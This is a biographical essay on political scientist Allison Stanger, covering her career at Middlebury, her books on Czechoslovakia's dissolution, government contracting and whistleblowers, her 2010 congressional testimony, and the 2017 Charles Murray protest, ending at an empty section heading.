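# Allison Stanger: from international politics to technology and democracy

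## Who is Allison Stanger, and what was she trained to study?

Allison Stanger is an American political scientist who has taught since 1991 at Middlebury College, a liberal arts college in Vermont. She trained in mathematics and economics before she turned to the politics of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Her first book, published in 2000, was about the break-up of Czechoslovakia. She then wrote *One Nation Under Contract* (2009), on the private contractors who carry out much of American foreign policy, and *Whistleblowers* (2019), on insiders who expose wrongdoing. Since about 2017 she has written increasingly about technology companies and artificial intelligence. Another book, *Who Elected Big Tech?*, is forthcoming from Yale University Press.

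Stanger's current title is Middlebury Distinguished Endowed Professor. For more than a decade before that, she was the Russell J. Leng '60 Professor of International Politics and Economics. She had the new title by May 2024, when Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, published *Announcing the Institute for Rebooting Social Media's 2024-25 Visiting Scholars* (2024). Middlebury College's *Faculty and Staff*, the political science directory for fall 2026, lists Mark Williams as the Leng professor and Stanger as affiliated faculty, separate from the department's main list.

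She is also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems, and, according to the institute's *Allison Stanger*, sits on its Science Board. At Harvard she has led the GETTING-Plurality Research Network, which studies technology and democracy, with the political theorist Danielle Allen. It is unclear whether she still does. Middlebury College's faculty profile, *Allison Stanger*, lists her as a current co-director, but the profile at Harvard's Ash Center, a centre for democratic governance, also titled *Allison Stanger*, dates the role from February 2024 to January 2026. The Ash Center still lists her under "Leadership" on the network's page, with the same dates.

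Stanger is a 2026–27 Berlin Prize Fellow with a project on cryptocurrency governance. The American Academy in Berlin's *The 2026-27 Berlin Prize Fellows* (2026) lists her in the fall group. According to Middlebury College's *Allison Stanger Awarded Berlin Prize*, Allen nominated her. The college's provost, Michelle McCauley, has worked with her on how AI may affect higher education.

### From insurance to Soviet studies

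Stanger graduated from Ball State University in Indiana in 1982 with a Bachelor of Science in actuarial science and mathematics. Actuarial science applies probability to insurance. An actuary uses records of past deaths, accidents or fires to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, then sets a premium that should cover them. A year later, she earned a graduate diploma in economics from the London School of Economics. She used both qualifications in her first job, as a risk management analyst at the Equitable Life Assurance Society, an insurer in New York, from 1983 to 1984. In 1984 she was also a delegate from New York at the Democratic National Convention.

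She then changed direction at Harvard, where she won the Merle Fainsod Prize for academic promise in 1986 and took a master's degree in regional studies of the Soviet Union in 1988. Students in regional studies learn the language, history, politics and economy of one region, while political science students learn theories and methods meant to apply anywhere. Stanger also completed a doctorate in political science in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

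The profiles published by Stanger and her employers give the field of her doctorate but not the subject of her dissertation. Her languages, grants and fellowships are a better guide to what she worked on. She studied at Charles University in Prague, the Sorbonne in Paris and the Pushkin Institute in Moscow, and speaks Czech, French and Russian with varying fluency. Middlebury College lists the International Relations and Exchanges Board and the National Council for Soviet and East European Research among her funders, and both specialised in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. More general bodies, such as the National Science Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, also supported her.

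*Allison Stanger*, a speaker's biography from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, lists fellowships in the region she studied. One was at the Center for Economic Research and Graduate Education in Prague, which suggests that she continued with economics after she took up the region. Another was at Moscow's Institute for the Study of the USA and Canada, where she was among Russian scholars who studied her own country from outside.

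Stanger's first qualification, in mathematics, is the most relevant of her four to what she writes about now. None is in law or computer science, the two fields closest to that work.

### At Middlebury

Stanger joined Middlebury in 1991 as an assistant professor of political science. Russell Leng, after whom the chair she later held was named, had led the department for the previous three years. He studied international crises and the causes of war by testing hypotheses and looking for correlations. In Middlebury's obituary for Leng, who died in June 2026, his colleague Paul Nelson credited him with bringing that kind of science into a department that had relied on law, history and philosophy. Another colleague, David Rosenberg, remembered his "methodological tolerance". Although Stanger has a mathematical background, most of her work has stayed closer to the department's older methods, judging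 by the subjects of her books and articles, which include contracting, whistleblowing and the doctrine of just war.

Through the first half of the 1990s she held fellowships and grants to study East European languages and foreign policy, and she spent 1995–96 as a visiting scholar at Charles University. By 2001 she was an associate professor. She was a visiting associate professor of government at Harvard in 2001–02, and chaired Middlebury's political science department from 2009 to 2012. For some of that period she was also a part-time adviser to the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which does long-range thinking for the Secretary of State.

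Stanger's teaching has been broader than her research. The courses in her Middlebury profile include the political development of France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the feudal period, American foreign policy since the Second World War, and a seminar on liberty and equality in American political thought. Two others concern technology, including "Who Elected Big Tech?", which she taught in fall 2022. Students in that course began by asking how Google, Twitter and Facebook could silence an elected American president.

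The course "The Politics of Virtual Realities" is probably much older. It starts with the US Constitution and the argument that it cannot by itself keep the internet from becoming a place of manipulation, then covers whose laws should govern a space that belongs to no country. Its cases include Barack Obama's campaign strategies, Google's activities abroad and the WikiLeaks controversy, which were in the news from about 2008 to 2011. The course was on her list by 2016, so she was teaching the politics of the internet before she began to publish regularly on the companies that run it. Her last listed lecture courses date from spring 2024, around the time her title changed. Since then the college has listed her only for theses and independent projects.

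Stanger became known well beyond the college after an event there in March 2017. She had agreed to moderate a talk by the political scientist Charles Murray, whom students had invited. Protesters shut the talk down and then tried to stop the car in which she and Murray were leaving, and she suffered a concussion. In 2025 the Columbia Academic Freedom Council gave her its Academic Freedom Award for her defence of free speech, with a citation titled *Allison Stanger*.

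### The Rohatyn Center

Her longest administrative job was at what is now the Rohatyn Center for Global Affairs, Middlebury's base for lectures, conferences and student research on international subjects. Some accounts say she ran a predecessor, the Geonomics Center, from 1999 to 2002, and also ran the Rohatyn Center from its start in 1999. The dates overlap because, according to Middlebury's own papers, these were the same centre, which was repeatedly renamed.

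The center Stanger directed began as the Geonomics Institute, then became the Geonomics Center for International Studies, and was renamed the Center for International Affairs in the academic year 2000–01. Stanger wrote in that year's annual report, published by Middlebury College, that she was in her second year as director, so she must have started in 1999. On 22 March 2002, Middlebury College (2002) announced a $1 million endowment gift from the Felix and Elizabeth Rohatyn Foundation and a new name, the Rohatyn Center for International Affairs. According to Middlebury College, the dedication took place on 12 October 2002. Stanger stayed until the summer of 2012, when the geographer Tamar Mayer succeeded her. The student newspaper, The Middlebury Campus, still used the 2002 name that October in *Rohatyn Celebrates 10 Year Anniversary*, so the change to "Global Affairs" came after Stanger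 had left.

Stanger directed Middlebury's Rohatyn Center from 1999 to 2012, except in 2001–02, when she was at Harvard and Edward Knox stood in for her. Middlebury and the Columbia Academic Freedom Council both describe her as the founding director. That is correct for the centre under Rohatyn's name, but the institution existed before she became director. Middlebury College's *News and Publications* credits Robert A. Jones, an alumnus and trustee, as a cofounder of the body that became the Rohatyn Center.

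Felix Rohatyn, the donor, was an investment banker who had led the rescue of New York City's finances in the 1970s and later served as US ambassador to France. He occasionally taught with Stanger. She told Middlebury College for its obituary of him, *Felix G. Rohatyn ’49*, that she had set up a team of student interns to do the research for his first book.

The annual report for 2000–01 describes the job before the gift. The centre ran symposia on Latin America, Africa and South Asia, several of them organised by students. It also held a round table on the future of Jerusalem with Israeli and Palestinian speakers. One of the year's lecturers was Anne-Marie Slaughter, then a professor at Harvard Law School, who later directed the Policy Planning Staff while Stanger advised it.

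The centre also broadcast two talks live over the internet, which was still a novelty for a small college. George Joulwan, a former NATO commander, spoke about the uses of force, and the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh spoke about propaganda in the Gulf War. Both took questions from the room and from viewers as far away as Colombo and Vladivostok. In her director's report, Stanger wrote enthusiastically of the "unparalleled opportunities for education and communication across borders" that technology offered. These were her first recorded comments on the internet, and she made them after using it successfully. But such reports are partly meant to promote the centre, so her comments should not be read as a theory of the internet.

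At Harvard she sat on a committee that awarded $350,000 to students for work in Europe and Africa. She noticed that Middlebury had no similar programme, despite its pride in international studies, and after her return she started one to fund travel for student research. The Middlebury Campus' *Five Students Receive Inaugural International Research Travel Grants* (2003) covered the first round, with awards of up to $3,500 for projects in countries from China to Uganda. The Middlebury Campus reported that by the anniversary in 2012, the centre had hosted more than 1,000 speakers and administered more than $250,000 in grants for undergraduate research abroad.

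### The book on Czechoslovakia

Stanger drew on her training in the region and its languages for *Irreconcilable Differences? Explaining Czechoslovakia's Dissolution*, which she edited and translated with Michael Kraus, a fellow political scientist at Middlebury. Rowman and Littlefield published the book in 2000. Václav Havel, the playwright and dissident who had been Czechoslovakia's last president, wrote the foreword.

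Czechs and Slovaks founded a common state in 1918. Communist rule there collapsed in late 1989, and the state dissolved on 31 December 1992, without violence or a referendum. Václav Klaus in the Czech lands and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia, who had won the June 1992 elections, negotiated the separation. Polls at the time found no majority for it in either republic. Havel, who wrote the foreword, opposed the split and resigned the presidency in July 1992.

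People soon called the separation the "velvet divorce", and Kraus and Stanger took their title, *Irreconcilable Differences?*, from the language of divorce courts. The question mark leaves open whether the differences between the two nations really were irreconcilable, which would largely explain the split, or whether something else broke up the country.

Scholars have proposed several causes for the break-up of Czechoslovakia. One is the economy, since the move to a free market eliminated far more jobs in Slovakia than in the Czech lands. Another is the ambition of the two leaders, each of whom could govern more freely in a smaller state. A third is the constitution that the new democracy inherited from the communist period. One chamber of the federal parliament had 75 Czech and 75 Slovak deputies, and a constitutional amendment needed three-fifths of each group, or 45 votes, so any 31 deputies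 from one side could block it. This veto had been a formality under one-party rule, but it became a real obstacle to any new bargain between the republics once elections were free.

The editors also worked as translators, which implies that at least part of the volume was first written in another language, presumably Czech or Slovak. Stanger had not yet made such direct use of her years of language study.

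She returned to the general problem in 2010 with a chapter called "Prejudice and the Shadow of the Past in the Emergence of Cooperation". The title adapts a phrase from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The "shadow of the future" is the weight that players give to later meetings. Two parties who expect to deal with each other again have a reason not to cheat today. Stanger's "shadow of the past" refers to what the parties remember, a natural concern for someone who had worked on Czechs and Slovaks.

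### Main posts

Most of the dates below come from Middlebury. Those for the Stanford posts come from *Allison Stanger*, a profile at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS). Middlebury lists only 2020 for the Library of Congress chair, while TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, lists 2020–21 in its own profile, also titled *Allison Stanger*.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
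| 1983–84 | Risk management analyst, Equitable Life Assurance Society |
| 1991– | Faculty member, Middlebury College |
| 1995–96 | Visiting scholar, Charles University, Prague |
| 1999–2012 | Director, Rohatyn Center and its predecessors, Middlebury |
| 2001–02 | Visiting associate professor of government, Harvard |
| 2009–11 | Part-time adviser, Policy Planning Staff, US State Department |
| 2009–12 | Chair, Department of Political Science, Middlebury |
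| by 2011 | Russell J. Leng '60 Professor, Middlebury |
| 2019–20 | Senior fellow, Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard |
| 2020–21 | Cary and Ann Maguire Chair, Library of Congress |
| 2020–21 | Fellow, CASBS, Stanford |
| 2021–23 | Research affiliate, CASBS, Stanford |
| by 2022 | External professor, Santa Fe Institute |
| by 2024 | Middlebury Distinguished Endowed Professor |
| 2024–25 | Visiting scholar, Institute for Rebooting Social Media, Harvard |
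| 2024–26 | Senior fellow, Ash Center, and co-director, GETTING-Plurality, Harvard |
| 2026–27 | Berlin Prize Fellow, American Academy in Berlin |

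## What did her books on contractors and whistleblowers argue?

In *One Nation Under Contract* (2009), Stanger argued that the US government no longer properly supervised the private organisations that did much of its foreign policy work. That book led her to write *Whistleblowers: Honesty in America from Washington to Trump* (2019). She explained in a New Hampshire Public Radio interview, *Whistleblowers* (2019), that contracting hides public work behind both commercial confidentiality and security classification, and she wondered what would keep the people in charge honest.

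### How contractors took over the work

The federal government employed about as many people in 2008 as in 1963, although its budget had more than tripled after inflation. In *One Nation Under Contract* (2010), a Carnegie Council talk about the book, Stanger said that contractors filled part of this gap between spending and staffing. She also said that the population had doubled, but it grew by only about 60 percent. Much of the extra money went to pensions and health insurance, which need few officials per dollar spent.

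Both parties had turned to contractors to save money and get around slow bureaucracies. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan sped this up, because the volunteer army was too small to fight both alone. At the height of the Vietnam War, contractors made up about 14 percent of the American presence there. In 2009 they made up 48 percent of the Pentagon's workforce in Iraq and 57 percent in Afghanistan. Stanger thought that without contractors the government would have needed a draft, which would have changed the politics of both wars.

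The government had also outsourced much of its diplomacy and foreign aid. By Stanger's figures for 2008, contracts and grants took 83 percent of the State Department's requested budget and 99 percent of spending at USAID, the foreign aid agency. Her figure for the Pentagon was 82 percent, which overstates the share of its total spending. Congress was paying for the wars through supplementary bills outside the regular budget, and Stanger told the Carnegie Council audience that this inflated the percentages. The Pentagon's contracts and grants came to $396.5 billion, which was closer to 60 percent of its total funds that year, about $666 billion including the war money.

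Stanger took her spending totals from USAspending.gov, a public website on federal contracts and grants. She told Harper's, in *One Nation Under Contract* (2011), that she had no security clearance and could not have written the book without such data. Her written statement to the Senate Budget Committee, *Testimony of Allison Stanger* (2010), breaks the spending down by agency. The dollar amounts below are hers, and the last column corrects her percentages.

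| Agency | Contracts in 2000 | Contracts in 2008 | Increase according to Stanger | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | $133.2 billion | $391.9 billion | 294% | 194% |
| Health and Human Services | $4.1 billion | $13.1 billion | 320% | 220% |
| State | $1.3 billion | $5.6 billion | 431% | 331% |
| USAID | $478.6 million | $3.3 billion | 690% | 590% |

She had calculated the 2008 figure as a percentage of the 2000 figure and called that the increase. She made the same mistake in Harper's. Her amounts also aren't adjusted for inflation, which was about 25 percent over the period, but even after that adjustment the Pentagon's contracts more than doubled.

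### Why she blamed the government

In *One Nation Under Contract*, Stanger argued that the problem was the absence of good government, and that the country needed outsourcing as long as someone managed it well. She did not want officials to take all this work back, partly because of her training in Soviet studies. She told a Carnegie Council audience that she knew command economies well and instinctively distrusted calls for more government employees. She also admired some private ventures in foreign policy. When bureaucratic obstacles kept the US government from paying to remove nuclear material from a site near Belgrade, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, paid the $5 million.

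She objected to what she called "laissez-faire outsourcing", in which the government hands over the supervision along with the work. Her main example was Deepwater, a 25-year plan, begun in 2002, to modernise the Coast Guard's ships and aircraft. The Coast Guard let a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman choose the contractors and evaluate its own performance. The venture gave most of the work to its two parent companies. Four years into the plan, the Coast Guard had fewer working vessels than at the start, and the expected cost had risen from $17 billion to $24 billion. Her case against bad contracting already included a whistleblower, a former Lockheed engineer who finally posted a YouTube video to expose what was going on.

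The Pentagon admitted that $8.2 billion had passed through contracts in Iraq without proper records, some of it as pallets of cash. Its auditors could not explain payments of $68.2 million to the United Kingdom and $45.3 million to Poland. In a passage from the book that Harper's printed, Stanger noted more than 300 reported cases of contracting mistakes or abuse in Iraq. Two senior government watchdogs told Congress in 2008 that they knew of nobody who had lost a job or a promotion over them.

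This is good evidence of weak oversight, but it does not show whether contractors cost more than officials would have. When Harper's asked Stanger whether outsourcing had saved taxpayers any money, she described the waste but did not compare the two costs.

She also worried that contracting let the government take on wars and rebuilding projects it could not staff itself, and that officials who saw most of the real work go to contractors were losing their sense of what only a government can do.

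Stanger wanted to shift money from the military to civilian agencies and train officials to manage networks of contractors, which she called "smart-sourcing". She also called for "radical transparency", with every contract and subcontract posted online. She would reserve soldiering for the government, and she counted armed escorts in war zones as soldiering.

David Isenberg, who writes on private military companies, reviewed the book favourably in the Cato Institute's *One Nation Under Contract*. He thought that few other authors had understood what was happening, and that her chapter disputing the supposed savings was alone worth the price. But he objected to Stanger calling the militarisation of foreign policy "inadvertent", which he thought was too kind to policymakers. Her own evidence partly supports him. Perhaps nobody planned the overall result, but politicians chose to give the Pentagon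 work outside its usual role. If hiring contractors let them avoid a draft, they also had a motive to keep doing it.

The book also reached people in the government it described. Spalding (2010) called it timely and thought-provoking in *The Business of Governing*, published in the Foreign Service Journal, a magazine for American diplomats. Stanger briefed Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, in October 2009. According to the Vermont weekly Seven Days, Stanger, a Middlebury College professor, told Clinton that she was offering "the Green Mountain view", an outsider's look at Washington. From 2009 to 2011 she was also a part-time consultant to the Policy Planning Staff of the State Department, one of the departments whose contracting she criticised.

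### Her testimony in 2010

An inherently governmental function is a task that only public officials may perform. A 1998 law, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act, defines it as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that a federal employee must do it. This definition is nearly circular because it does not explain which tasks are public enough to need an official.

The question had become urgent in Iraq. In September 2007, guards from the company Blackwater, working for the State Department, opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square and killed 17 civilians. Such guards may have to decide within seconds whether to kill someone on behalf of the United States. If only officials are allowed to make that decision, the State Department cannot hire a company to make it.

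Congress had set up the Commission on Wartime Contracting to study contracting in the two wars. The transcript of its 18 June hearing, *Are Private Security Contractors Performing Inherently Governmental Functions?* (2010), records Allan Burman explaining guidance he had signed as a procurement official in 1992. The guidance treated the likely use of deadly force in uncontrolled public places as a reason not to contract work out, but it allowed contracts for armed guards and convoy security.

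Stanger told the commission that armed contractors were performing inherently governmental functions in both countries. She borrowed her test from Milton Friedman, an economist who championed minimal government. In her written statement, which appears at length in HuffPost's *Inherent or Non-Inherent*, she argued that even Friedman counted defence against foreign enemies among the government's basic functions, and that "moving" security contractors, who escorted people and convoys, were taking part in it. She singled out these guards because they were the most likely to fire their weapons, and asked Congress to phase them out in war zones and use government employees instead.

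Friedman's list shows that a government must provide defence, but not that its own employees must do every part of it. Stanger therefore needed further reasons, and she gave six:

- Terrorists are also private actors who use force, so hired guns make it harder for the United States to call their violence illegitimate.
- At least 90 percent of private guards in Afghanistan were Afghans, and their pay strengthened local warlords while the United States was trying to build up a state.
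- Nobody outside could trace the money through the subcontracts.
- Other countries might copy the practice.
- Soldiers worked beside contractors who earned two or three times as much.
- With guards for hire, Washington could attempt more abroad than it should.

Stan Soloway, who led a trade association of government contractors, disagreed. He said the guards protected people and property and, to his knowledge, took no part in offensive operations. He also cited General David Petraeus, who had said he would need more than twice as many soldiers to replace the 15,000 guards working for the Pentagon. The difficulty of replacing them is a reason to go slowly, as Stanger proposed, but it does not show that contractors should do the work.

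The political scientist Deborah Avant suggested a more flexible test, based on the local threat, the particular job and how firmly the government controls the guards. This test deals better with a guard at a fixed post who comes under attack, which a ban on moving security would not cover.

On 15 July, Stanger spoke to the Senate Budget Committee mainly about missing information. A 2006 law, which Barack Obama had co-sponsored as a senator, required the government to publish data on subcontracts by January 2009, but it still had not done so. After officials redesigned USAspending.gov in early 2010, the page that promised the data was gone. Meanwhile, congressional investigators had found that American money was reaching the Taliban through subcontractors.

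Stanger did not treat every contract as a scandal. During that year's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a reporter wanted her to be outraged that contractors were doing most of the clean-up. She told him this was entirely acceptable because permanent staff would have little to do between emergencies, and the story never ran.

Her third appearance, on 22 September, was before the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bank rescue that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The number of private firms the Treasury had hired to help run the rescue had grown from 11 to 52 by October 2009. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-901*, Stanger objected that a firm could be the Treasury's financial agent while receiving rescue money from it. The ethics rules for federal employees did not apply to contractors. She doubted that anyone would enforce the rules on conflicts of interest, and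 wanted the government to publish the prices in its contracts so that the public could judge for itself.

A panel member asked the witnesses to grade the Treasury. Steven Schooner, a procurement professor, gave it an A-plus by world standards, but Stanger declined to give a grade because the Treasury had acted in an emergency. In a report it adopted unanimously the following month, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) complained that the public could not see the subcontracts for the bank rescue. Stanger had made the same complaint about government in general.

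### Whistleblowing before and after 1778

This kind of transparency depends on officials publishing what they should, and the missing page had shown that they might not. When officials withhold information, a whistleblower can reveal it.

Stanger begins her history with Esek Hopkins, the commander of the Continental Navy during the American Revolution. Some of his officers asked Congress to remove him and accused him, among other things, of torturing British prisoners. Hopkins had two of his critics arrested and sued others for libel. Congress dismissed him and paid his critics' legal costs. In July 1778 it resolved that everyone in the service of the United States had a duty to report misconduct to Congress or another proper authority. Stanger calls this the world's first whistleblower protection law, according to *Whistle-Blowing* (Portside, 2019), a largely favourable review by Scott McLemee.

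The resolution's best-known passage creates a duty to report but sets no penalty for retaliation. The officers' real protection was the money for their lawyers, and McLemee notes that this set no precedent. Because the duty was to inform the authorities, the resolution is a better model for an official complaint than for a leak to a newspaper.

Stanger then turns to the Civil War, when fraud by military suppliers led to the False Claims Act of 1863. The act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Later chapters cover the corruption of the Gilded Age and the Espionage Act of 1917.

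Throughout her book on whistleblowers, Stanger tries to understand why Americans praise whistleblowers and then punish them once the press loses interest, according to Hirsch's academic review, *Whistleblowers*. One of her examples is Bunny Greenhouse, a Pentagon contracting official who objected to a no-bid contract for work in Iraq. Someone set booby traps in Greenhouse's office, and she tripped and hurt her knee.

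### Whistleblowers, leakers and dissenters

Stanger defines a whistleblower as an insider who has evidence of illegal or improper conduct and takes it to the authorities or the press. In government, such conduct must break the law or violate constitutional norms. Other leakers may reveal secrets just to win an argument over policy. She told New Hampshire Public Radio that all whistleblowers are leakers, but this contradicts her own definition, which includes officials who complain to an inspector general without leaking anything.

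Stanger calls whistleblowing a cousin of civil disobedience. Rosa Parks, an outsider, broke a segregation law to show that the law was unjust, whereas a whistleblower is an insider who usually accuses others of breaking the rules. Dissent differs from both. The State Department has a formal "dissent channel" for diplomats who disagree with policy. When a retired diplomat asked Stanger on air whether using it counted as whistleblowing, she replied that a healthy organisation deals with complaints internally, and that whistleblowers become important when it does not.

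Stanger does not consider motive when deciding who counts as a whistleblower. She includes Mark Felt, the FBI official known as Deep Throat in the Watergate scandal, because of what he revealed, even though he wanted to run the bureau and his revelations hurt a rival. In an article quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Stanger's Whistleblowers hits stands, makes headlines*, she wrote that Americans should judge whistleblowers by the content of their complaints.

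She did not always follow her own rule that a leak counts as whistleblowing only if it contains evidence of misconduct, whatever the leaker's motive. In a passage that Portside quotes from the book, she judges leaks about Donald Trump by their purpose instead. She accepts that all leaks from the intelligence agencies are unlawful, but calls them nonpartisan whistleblowing "when their purpose is to expose" the president's attack on the rule of law.

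Yale University Press published the book on 24 September 2019, six days after The Washington Post reported on a whistleblower's complaint about Trump. The timing brought it attention, some of it unwelcome. In *Book review of Crisis of Conscience*, Robert Kaiser, a former managing editor of the Post, compared Stanger's book with a much longer one by the journalist Tom Mueller and decided that hers had "much less to offer". He preferred Mueller's detailed stories of individual whistleblowers and said little about the distinctions Stanger was trying to draw.

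Kaiser also found an error. Stanger had written that The New York Times named Daniel Ellsberg in its first story on the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that he had given to the paper in 1971. The story did not name him, as Stanger herself said in her radio interview that October. But Kaiser exaggerated when he added that Ellsberg's role stayed secret for years. Ellsberg surrendered to the authorities about two weeks after the first story and admitted giving the papers to the press.

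### Edward Snowden

National security is the hard case for whistleblowing because a government needs some secrets to protect its citizens, and can use the same secrecy to hide its crimes. Ordinary whistleblower laws do not protect an employee who gives classified documents to the press, even if the documents are evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can charge that person under the Espionage Act. Stanger thinks democracy needs whistleblowers in national security too.

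In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge collection of classified files, some of which showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Stanger interviewed Snowden and the people who led the NSA at the time. In the book she suggests that Americans may one day see Snowden as their first "traitor-patriot".

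She also divides Snowden's case by date, considering him a leaker before 2015 and a whistleblower afterwards. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records, and the next month Congress banned it. The historian Jill Lepore (2019), in *Edward Snowden and the Rise of Whistle-Blower Culture*, an essay for The New Yorker, enjoyed the book but called this distinction a Catch-22, since the court could rule against the programme only because Snowden had broken the law to reveal it.

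Lepore's objection is strong. The court found in 2015 that the programme had been illegal all along, so by Stanger's own definition Snowden was exposing illegal conduct in 2013. Stanger also said on the radio that a whistleblower needs only a reason to believe that something is wrong, and Snowden had that from the start. The year 2015 is better understood as when everyone else could be sure. But the ruling covered only the telephone records. Snowden's files also included a memo on the monitoring of 35 world leaders' calls, which is different from spying on Americans, and "traitor-patriot" suits that mixture better than either of Stanger's other labels.

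Lepore also questioned Stanger's decision to treat corporate whistleblowers as a separate case and leave them out of the book. Snowden worked for a private company when he took the NSA's files, and Stanger had shown in her previous book how many people were in his position.

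## How did she come to write about Big Tech?

Stanger was teaching the politics of the internet by 2011 and planning a book about it by 2016, before protesters injured her at an event in March 2017. That event drew her into public arguments about free speech, which later became central to her work on technology companies.

### Before 2017

Stanger taught a course called "The Politics of Virtual Realities" in spring 2011, according to Middlebury College's *Politics of Virtual Realities*. Its cases included Second Life, an online world that people explored through animated characters, and Google's censorship policies in China. By spring 2015 she had dropped Second Life and added cybersecurity, "virtual war" and WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. Snowden's files had shown in 2013 that the NSA was obtaining data from Google, Facebook and other companies, so a course on the internet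 now had to cover espionage too.

She spent 2015–16 as a cybersecurity fellow at New America, a Washington think tank. New America's *The 2015-16 Cybersecurity Fellows* (2016), dated 9 May, lists two books she was working on. One was the history of whistleblowing, then called *Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Leaks*. The other was *Consumers vs. Citizens*, whose subtitle mentioned, among other things, how the internet was changing American national security. She was also teaching a course called "Cybersecurity". The planned subtitle suggests she still saw the internet mainly as a matter of national security, the subject of much of her earlier work.

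*Consumers vs. Citizens* never appeared under that title, but Stanger kept the idea. She told Naudet (2022), in *Big Tech's Rise to Political Power*, that people want free social media as consumers, but that it has been bad for them as citizens because the companies use their data to manipulate them. The two roles conflict because each user gets all the convenience of a free service, while the damage to elections is spread over the whole country, so one person who quits loses the convenience and hardly reduces the damage.

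### The Charles Murray event

In February 2017, two groups of students asked Stanger to moderate talks, one by Edward Snowden and the other by Charles Murray of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. She agreed to both. Snowden spoke by video link without trouble.

Students objected to Murray mainly because of *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which he and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein argued that intelligence is partly inherited and that genes probably help explain why average test scores differ between racial groups. Critics replied that the second claim does not follow from the first. If a gardener sows the same packet of seed in good soil and in poor soil, genes may explain why heights vary within each plot, but the soil explains why the average height differs between the plots.

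Some opponents also thought the visit would do harm, whatever Murray said. The Middlebury Campus' *Open Letter to President Patton* quotes alumni who called his invitation "a threat" rather than an educational opportunity. The signatories feared he would inflame racism when hate crimes were already rising.

On 2 March, protesters in the hall kept Murray from speaking for about 20 minutes, and officials then took him to another room for a livestream. *Murray and Middlebury* (2017), a colleague's account, describes how Stanger challenged him there on race, genes and intelligence. Some of her questions came from other professors, and students could send theirs by Twitter. Protesters banged on the windows and set off fire alarms.

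A college spokesman said in Seven Days' *'Mob' Attacks Middlebury Prof and Controversial Speaker Charles Murray* (2017) that 20 or 30 people attacked Stanger and Murray when they left the building. Someone pulled Stanger's hair and injured her neck. Protesters climbed on the car and rocked it. She spent a week in a dark room with a concussion, and in 2025 the Columbia Academic Freedom Council wrote that she was still dealing with the effects.

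The police never identified who had injured Stanger, and they brought no charges. They told VTDigger (2017) that several people in the confrontation were not Middlebury students. They also believed that up to eight masked people had used tactics that suggested training in obstruction.

Stanger described the attack in The New York Times on 13 March. She criticised both the protesters and the colleagues who had judged Murray without reading him, and she disputed the Southern Poverty Law Center's description of him as a white nationalist. But she rejected the popular explanation that elite colleges had produced spoiled and intolerant students, as VTDigger reported. She put much of the blame on Donald Trump. She argued that his attacks on Muslims and the press had taught students that "Speech can become action."

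In a second article, on 3 April, she described a campus divided between people who put the free exchange of ideas first and those who put inclusion and social justice first. She thought many in the middle kept quiet for fear of being called racist. She also complained of unequal treatment. According to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Professor injured, students sanctioned at Middlebury College in Vermont after conservative speaker* (2017), Middlebury's president, Laurie Patton, had distanced herself from Murray's views when she introduced him, but the college had issued no disclaimer for Snowden.

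Patton apologised to Murray and the audience the next day. Middlebury College eventually disciplined 74 students, 48 of them for the first stage of the disruption in the hall. The other 26 faced a judicial board over more serious conduct there or outside. The penalties ranged from probation to a permanent note on a student's record, and the college suspended nobody. Professors from across the country still thought this too harsh, and wrote to Patton that students had a right to reasonable protest and that the college should have protected their speech as well as Murray's.

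### What she told Congress about campus speech

On 26 October 2017, Stanger testified before the Senate HELP Committee, which is responsible for education. Her written statement, in the committee's *Exploring Free Speech on College Campuses* (2019), gives three reasons for what had happened. Middlebury was a liberal college in a liberal state, "a bubble within a bubble", where Murray attracted more anger than he might have elsewhere. A small minority of professors had cheered on the protests without encouraging students to read him first. And some students and professors believed that silencing a speaker could serve social justice.

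She also rejected any distinction between the shouting inside the hall and the violence outside it, and saw a "direct line" from one to the other. The college's findings partly support her, since it punished some students for what they did outside. But nobody knows who pulled her hair, so nobody can say whether anything said on campus had influenced that person.

Stanger told the senators that the protesters' emotions were "real and justified", because some students of colour had come from cities to one of the whitest states in the country and found themselves among the very rich. She accepted that a campus needs some safe spaces, such as sports teams. But she did not want colleges to police "symbolic violence", a term for speech or customs that demean people, because treating speech as violence seems to justify a violent reply. She also wanted departments to stop trying to censor one another.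 The sociology and anthropology department had pressed political science to withdraw its co-sponsorship of Murray's talk.

More than 100 Middlebury professors had signed a petition for free expression. Stanger noticed that many of them had studied or lived under an authoritarian regime, had relatives in conservative states, or were older. She fit all three descriptions, the first because she had worked for years on communist Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union.

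She spoke less about Middlebury in her opening remarks on 22 May 2018, in the House Oversight Committee's *Challenges to the Freedom of Speech on College Campuses* (2018). She had told the Senate that a range of viewpoints was an asset to any college. Now she warned that balancing left and right was a political project, and said scholars should judge an argument regardless of who made it. She thought universities should solve the problem themselves.

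She also quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany. Arendt thought that constant lying makes people stop believing anything, rather than making them believe the lies, and that a ruler can then do as he pleases with them. Stanger has since become a senior adviser to a humanities network named after Arendt.

She did not mention technology companies in her Senate statement or in these remarks, but the Middlebury dispute raised a legal problem that also applies to them. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it did not require Middlebury, a private college, to let Murray speak. Stanger had to defend his talk on educational principle instead. A social media company can also silence a speaker without violating the First Amendment, and she later made this gap central to her book. Stanger did not draw the connection when she explained the book to Naudet,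 so it remains an inference from the order of events.

### From Santa Fe to Vienna

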